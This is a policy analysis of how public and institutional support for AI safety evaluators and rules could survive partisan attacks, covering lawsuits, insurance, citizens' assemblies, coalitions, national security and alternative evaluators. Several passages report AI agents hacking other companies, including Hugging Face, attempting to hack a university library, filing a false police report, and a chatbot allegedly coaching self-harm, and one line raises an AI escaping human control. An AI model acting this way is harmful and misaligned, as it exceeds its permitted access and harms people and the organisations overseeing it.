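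DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether accusing an AI of political bias makes it less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the person's party made it 28% less persuasive, and people argued back more. Critics made a similar accusation when they called METR a "far-left" organisation. The chatbot kept most of its influence despite the warning, perhaps because people could judge its arguments for themselves, which they can't do with a safety test they don't understand.

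Other work doesn't fill the gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, varied the design of AI rules but not who supported them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run until November 2026, prompts participants to think about AI in terms of different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. It has no published results.

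### Why a real campaign may work differently

Most of these effects come from answers people gave minutes after reading a message. Zhang did not survey people again later, so we don't know how long the fall in trust lasted. Most of the answers were also opinions that had no consequences for the people who gave them, although the article requests and donations show that some people acted on their distrust.

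Everyone in the treated group read the message, but many people never hear about a real controversy. If only one in five Trump supporters had learned of *Nature*'s endorsement, Trump supporters' average trust in the journal's knowledge would have fallen by 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.85. Their average trust in scientists' knowledge would have fallen by about 0.03, too little for a normal poll to detect.

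A real campaign could also do more damage than one message in a survey, because people might hear an accusation dozens of times from friends, broadcasters and politicians they like. But they might hear replies too, and no experiment described here tested the effect of months of both. The experiments also didn't follow legislators, donors or developers, whose decisions matter more to AI evaluators than the average voter's opinion.

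### Where the polls agree and disagree

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The EPA experiment makes it more plausible that Republican control of the government caused at least part of this change.

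Polls and experiments seem to conflict on whether the public wants scientists in politics. In the survey *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, most people in most countries thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking. Yet people in the experiments often rated scientists lower for taking a side. Both findings can be true if, when a pollster asks, people picture a scientist they agree with. Americans were also already divided by party. In a Pew poll cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

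Experiments on party cues suggest that Republican support for AI rules should have fallen after Trump posted that the danger from AI was a hoax, but the October polling showed no collapse. Many Republicans may not have seen the posts, and Trump's later promise of an "AI Force" may have weakened that message. Republicans may also have had firmer opinions about AI than people have about an invented trade agreement. If that is the reason, Trump could more easily turn his supporters against an evaluator they had never heard of than against regulation itself.

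## Other sources of legitimacy and whether they would hold

If party leaders can discredit an unfamiliar evaluator more easily than they can discredit regulation itself, AI safety measures would be more secure with support that doesn't depend on evaluators' reputations. Courts, insurers, citizens' assemblies, political coalitions, security agencies and evaluators with other funders could each provide some. They would help only if they could withstand the attacks that had discredited the current experts, and several rely on those experts more than they appear to.

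### Liability and existing law

People harmed by a product can sue its maker, and states can sue to protect their residents. Judges and juries decide these cases under laws that mostly predate AI, and their authority doesn't depend on whether people trust METR.

In September 2026 Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", as Lind reports. She argued that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or unvetted products. Trump also favours relying on the existing courts, so critics would struggle to dismiss the idea as a plot by AI doomers.

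Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have acted on this idea. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others while OpenAI assured the public that the product was safe. OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry.

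Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI are Republicans, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They sued a month after Trump's "hoax" posts, and their complaints covered both chatbots and rogue AI agents that had hacked other companies. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Levy's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Trump's posts evidently didn't stop Republican officials from suing over AI dangers, though they had probably begun preparing the suits before he wrote them.

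The suits are mostly about honesty, so they depend less on experts. Consumer protection law forbids a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it, so a jury can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its own staff's warnings. New Mexico used this approach against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

A president can't dismiss a state attorney general or drop a state's lawsuit, so the control channel largely doesn't affect liability. But the cases are not fully independent. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states share counsel, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so an argument that defeats one suit may defeat several. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. If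 the US Supreme Court agreed, its ruling would bind the courts in all nine states. Congress could also override state claims.

Courts are slow, too. States sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would already bankrupt a developer, that threat gives it no extra reason to prevent one ten times worse.

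Meta's settlement could cost it up to $18 billion, so opponents could present the suits as a way for ambitious politicians and private lawyers to win a huge payout. That attack would do the most damage if the public came to believe the cases were about money.

Experts remain important in these cases. Florida accuses OpenAI of disregarding safety warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A plaintiff may need testimony from a psychiatrist and an engineer to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death, and the defence will hire its own experts. The remedies may require even more expertise. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, and a judge would need someone to test the models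 to enforce such an order.

### Insurance

Insurers can regulate an industry without a new law by refusing to cover customers who don't take precautions, or by charging them more. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several examples. In 1896, fire insurance underwriters founded the association that drafts many American fire codes, and car insurers have long funded an institute whose crash tests influence how manufacturers design cars. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, which gives people who distrust scientists a reason to take its judgment seriously.

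So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by withdrawing cover. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a standard form, available since January, that removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

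A few insurers do offer cover with conditions. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI. But these specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

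Insurers are cautious partly because many customers use the same few AI models. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million:

1. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten a year, or $10 million, and will almost never face more than 20.
2. If all the firms use one model, and a defect in it would harm them all, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But it arrives as a single bill for $1 billion about once a century.

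An insurer that can't raise $1 billion has to refuse the business, however accurately it estimates the average loss. This is a common-cause failure in a portfolio of insurance policies. Even the whole industry may be too small to cover the largest disasters. Anthropic gave investors that warning in November 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers.

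Governments have dealt with similar problems by promising to cover the largest losses, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. CSIS suggests preparing such a backstop for AI, and Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance. Both ideas would make the system depend more on politicians. A president has little control over private insurance because the states regulate it, but Congress could withdraw a federal backstop.

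Insurance also shares the limits of liability law, since an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that insurance works poorly for diffuse harms, long-term risks and harms whose cause nobody can trace. An AI that gradually escaped human control might fit all three.

Critics can fairly say that nobody elected the insurers. They can also use the argument about China, since the Chinese government is using insurance policy to speed up AI adoption while American insurers may be slowing it down. Public distrust of AI experts would harm insurers less, at least directly.

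Insurers depend heavily, though indirectly, on the same experts. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in London's insurance market, most answers about AI reflected "views and opinions rather than data". CSIS proposes to address this lack of data by creating a national database of AI incidents and licensing organisations to verify how companies manage AI risks. The database would sit at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, and the verifiers would do some of the same work as METR. A campaign against government testers and independent evaluators could therefore damage insurance as well.

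### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, about 20 to several hundred randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. The members don't need donors or votes, so the usual accusations against experts and politicians don't apply well to them. But nearly everyone affected by the result will have had no part in the assembly, and it adds legitimacy only if those people accept its work.

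Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this on 1,309 people in Ireland. Each person read about an invented political decision that went against their stated preference. The researchers randomly varied whether an assembly had discussed the issue, whether the final decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision.

People thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept losing, when an assembly had taken part. The benefit largely disappeared if the final decision went against the assembly's advice, regardless of whether politicians or voters made that decision. The effect came mainly from people with little trust in politics. This is promising for AI safety, because those people may be the hardest for expert bodies to win over.

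Whether people accept an assembly's decision also depends on who sits in it. When Irish respondents read that an assembly closely mirrored the population, their acceptance of an unwelcome decision rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain roughly halved if people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by five percentage points, and vanished at 20 points. An imbalance is hard to avoid when most people decline the invitation, as 97% did for a large Belgian assembly. Opponents of an AI assembly could say that only people who were already afraid of AI had taken part.

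Irish voters know these assemblies unusually well, so the effects may be weaker elsewhere. In a survey experiment across five European countries, reading about a climate assembly made little difference to most people, although some sceptical groups responded more. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies* reports that, in a British survey of around 3,000 people, trust was higher when those most affected had a bigger say, but it is much harder to decide who is most affected by AI.

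A French citizens' assembly on climate shows what can go wrong. Starting in 2019, 150 citizens met over several months and produced 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without a filter". Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53% of the proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. According to Ter-Minassian, some members felt that experts were steering the discussion, and activists lobbied members near the venue. A critic who distrusts experts could therefore accuse an assembly of being controlled by them. Letting members choose which experts to hear might help.

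Several groups have tried public deliberation on AI. Rose lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, panels in Utah, and the Alignment Assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Meta worked with Stanford University on deliberations that grew into a programme involving several companies, and Anthropic has asked the public to help write principles for an AI model. These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI usefully, but Rose, who used to work at Meta, admits that many early efforts were treated as optional extras and had little influence on decisions.

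He also cites Taiwan, where trust in government reportedly rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it introduced online deliberation and other reforms. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016, so the reforms may explain only part of the rise.

Assemblies offer some protection against the trust channel but very little against the control channel, since the government that sets one up can usually ignore it. An assembly paid for by AI companies also shares a funder with the people it is meant to guide. Because assemblies take months, they are better suited to lasting questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, than to deciding whether a new model is ready for release.

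### Broad coalitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories spanned an unusually wide political range, from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several religious leaders.

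A coalition that includes churches, unions and conservative broadcasters can reach people who would ignore a scientist. Experiments on party cues suggest that people are more willing to believe a correction from their own side, so a conservative broadcaster or a pastor may be able to defend a safety rule where METR can't. Churches and unions also have their own members and income, which helps them survive a campaign against AI safety donors.

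The evidence that coalitions change policy is mixed. Opposition from Republican governors helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025, but the superintelligence statement has not led to a ban. Signing a statement takes little effort, and it doesn't show that a group would give money or votes to save a testing institute.

The November 2026 suit against the five developers required a larger commitment. The plaintiffs include Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They describe AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. People can see why these incidents are worrying without knowing how to read a safety test. But the plaintiffs also tell the court that "science and independent experts in the field" support the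 developers' warnings, so their case would be weaker if nobody believed those experts.

Coalition partners want different things. Parents' groups may want age limits, and unions may want to protect jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, but their contract doesn't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

A reader of a blog by Leicht, an AI policy writer, suggested that the safety movement could appeal to populist voters by setting "tech elites" against ordinary people. That might work against AI companies, but the same voters could decide that evaluators are part of the elite too, since many evaluators share friends and former employers with the developers.

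Opponents would probably look for donors behind the coalition, as they did with METR in September. An old church or union could withstand that scrutiny better than a new advocacy group with the same funders as the evaluators. Critics could start with the Future of Life Institute's role in organising the superintelligence statement, even though most of the signatories did not need its money.

### National security

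Governments can also justify AI measures as protection against hostile states, hackers and terrorists. This appeals to politicians who dislike regulation, and it lets governments use strong powers. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI has no such power over developers.

The framing may have helped the British institute too, since it kept working after changing its name. But a new label may not work for long. Leicht warns that people will notice if an organisation's "head of AI security" makes the same arguments as its old head of AI safety.

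Scientists faced a similar problem when they argued for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s and early 1960s. To have influence, they had to accept that the United States needed nuclear weapons, which some of them had wanted to question. Other physicists, including Edward Teller, then argued against the ban on the same national security grounds. Senators heard equally qualified scientists disagree about whether a ban was workable, which damaged the scientists' reputation for objectivity. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. AI safety advocates who rely on security arguments should expect rival experts to argue that slowing down is the greater danger.

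The main drawback is secrecy. The government classified the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 and kept the rest of the framework from the public. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this would make people accept decisions on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Secrecy can protect testers from public argument for a while, but if they made a serious mistake, nobody outside could show that the rest of their work was sound.

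This option is the most exposed to the control channel, because a president appoints the heads of the security agencies and can change their priorities without a new law. The agencies are also open to partisan attack. Trump compared AI fears to the Russia investigation, which the FBI began and in which intelligence findings played a large part. A president who turned against the NSA's judgment of AI could repeat a story people already know.

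### Evaluators with other funders

METR's critics focused on its donors, so one response is to use evaluators with different funding. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements but are not government agencies. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

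Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose qualified centres to act as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money and gain nothing whether or not a model counts as dangerous. The Federation thinks the delay from this extra step would be manageable.

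Nobody has yet tried this with frontier models, so the evidence comes from the centres' past work on AI and cybersecurity. The centres would avoid METR's problem with donors, but their Defense Department funding creates a different one. If one of them judged an Anthropic model unsafe, the company's supporters could point to its dispute with the department and say that the Pentagon had bought the result.

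The proposal does little about the control channel. The same administration oversees CAISSI, the NSA and the Defense Department, so it could silence the centres along with the other testers. The proposal also wouldn't guarantee access, since developers take part in the current system voluntarily.

The centres would therefore work best alongside privately funded evaluators. A scandal about AI safety donors would not affect Lincoln Laboratory, and a new defence secretary could not cut METR's budget. If both found the same fault in a model, a critic would have to explain separately why each was wrong. Insurers could also fund evaluations, as car insurers do for crash tests. Each additional funder brings a conflict of interest, but evaluators with different conflicts are less likely to lose trust for the same reason.

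Few people know how to test frontier models, so even new evaluators with different funders would probably recruit from METR, CAISI and the developers. Critics could then make the same accusations about friendships and shared beliefs, and staff trained in the same way might miss the same dangers.

### When different options need the same experts

Most of these options need someone to say what an AI model can do. Courts need witnesses, insurers need risk estimates, assemblies need briefings, and security agencies need people who can run the tests. If they all relied on the same few evaluators, a loss of trust in those evaluators could make all these options fail together, even though they seem varied.

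In the worked example with five measures, making two of them immune to the shared shock cut the chance of total failure from 6% to about 0.25%. If there is an even chance that both actually depend on the discredited experts, the chance of total failure is about 3%, and half of the benefit is lost.

Some institutions can give people reasons to believe technical knowledge besides the experts' reputation, though they can't replace that knowledge. A court lets each side question the other's witnesses, so jurors don't have to trust any of them in advance. An insurer risks its own money on its estimate. Assembly members can ask questions for weeks and then explain their conclusions in ordinary language.

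Incidents can also reduce the need for trust in experts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI later admitted it. A coalition of 15 states then demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states didn't need a forecast to know that something had gone wrong, though they still needed investigators to find out how. Waiting for incidents is a poor plan if the first serious one could be a catastrophe.

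### Objections to a wider base of support

Wider support could make the rules less accurate, which is part of the case for expert leadership that Ter-Minassian sets out. The state lawsuits focus mainly on harm to chatbot users, especially children, which is easier to explain to a jury than a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Insurers largely ignore harms that no one can sue over.

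Rose answers that the public should choose the values and priorities while experts decide how to put them into practice. This division works for some questions. An assembly could decide how much risk people should accept for faster medical progress, and engineers could then design the tests. It works less well for capability thresholds, because setting them involves both values and facts. Still, a slightly cruder rule that lasts ten years may prevent more harm than an excellent one that the next government repeals.

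A coalition could also split because its members have different aims. Congress might offer parents' groups a strong child safety law in exchange for overriding state rules on catastrophic risks, and some would be tempted to accept. But allies can defend the same measure without agreeing on everything. Public records of AI incidents, for instance, would give insurers data, attorneys general evidence, and parents a way to check what companies tell them. CSIS considers an incident database the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on.

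Adding more participants need not cause the delay some people worry about, because most of these options don't require giving each group a veto. A state can sue while an insurer changes its policies and an evaluator publishes a report, all without one another's permission. Delay would be a problem if every new testing rule needed the approval of an assembly, an insurer and a research centre, since any of them could then hold it up while the technology moved on.

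Broad support can also protect bad rules, and this objection is harder to answer. If many groups had a stake in a computing threshold, they might defend it long after engineers had found ways to build dangerous models with less computing power. Under the present system, experts can correct a mistake quickly when the decision is theirs alone, and requiring wider support would partly remove that advantage.

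The table compares how well each option would resist the three channels:

| Option | Trust channel | Control channel | Resource channel | Experts it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and existing law | Mostly resists it; courts have their own authority | Resists presidents, but exposed to Congress and the Supreme Court | Partly exposed; states share counsel and legal arguments | Witnesses; testers to check court-ordered changes |
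| Insurance | Resists it directly, but exposed through its risk estimates | Mostly resists presidents; a federal backstop would weaken this | Exposed; insurers share scarce data and depend on the same few AI models | Risk modellers and verifiers |
| Citizens' assemblies | Partly resists it, if governments follow their advice | Exposed; governments can ignore them | Exposed when governments or developers pay | Experts to brief the members |
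| Broad coalitions | Resists it if partners have their own followers | Can't block an official's decision, but can raise its political cost | Resists it if partners have their own income | Sources for claims about danger |
| National security | Partly resists it; secrecy could make a later scandal worse | Highly exposed to the president | Has public money, but still needs access to models | Government testers |
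| Evaluators with other funders | Resists attacks on particular donors, but not on evaluators in general | Federal centres are exposed; private evaluators less so | Resists the loss of one funder, but not of staff or model access | Evaluators themselves |
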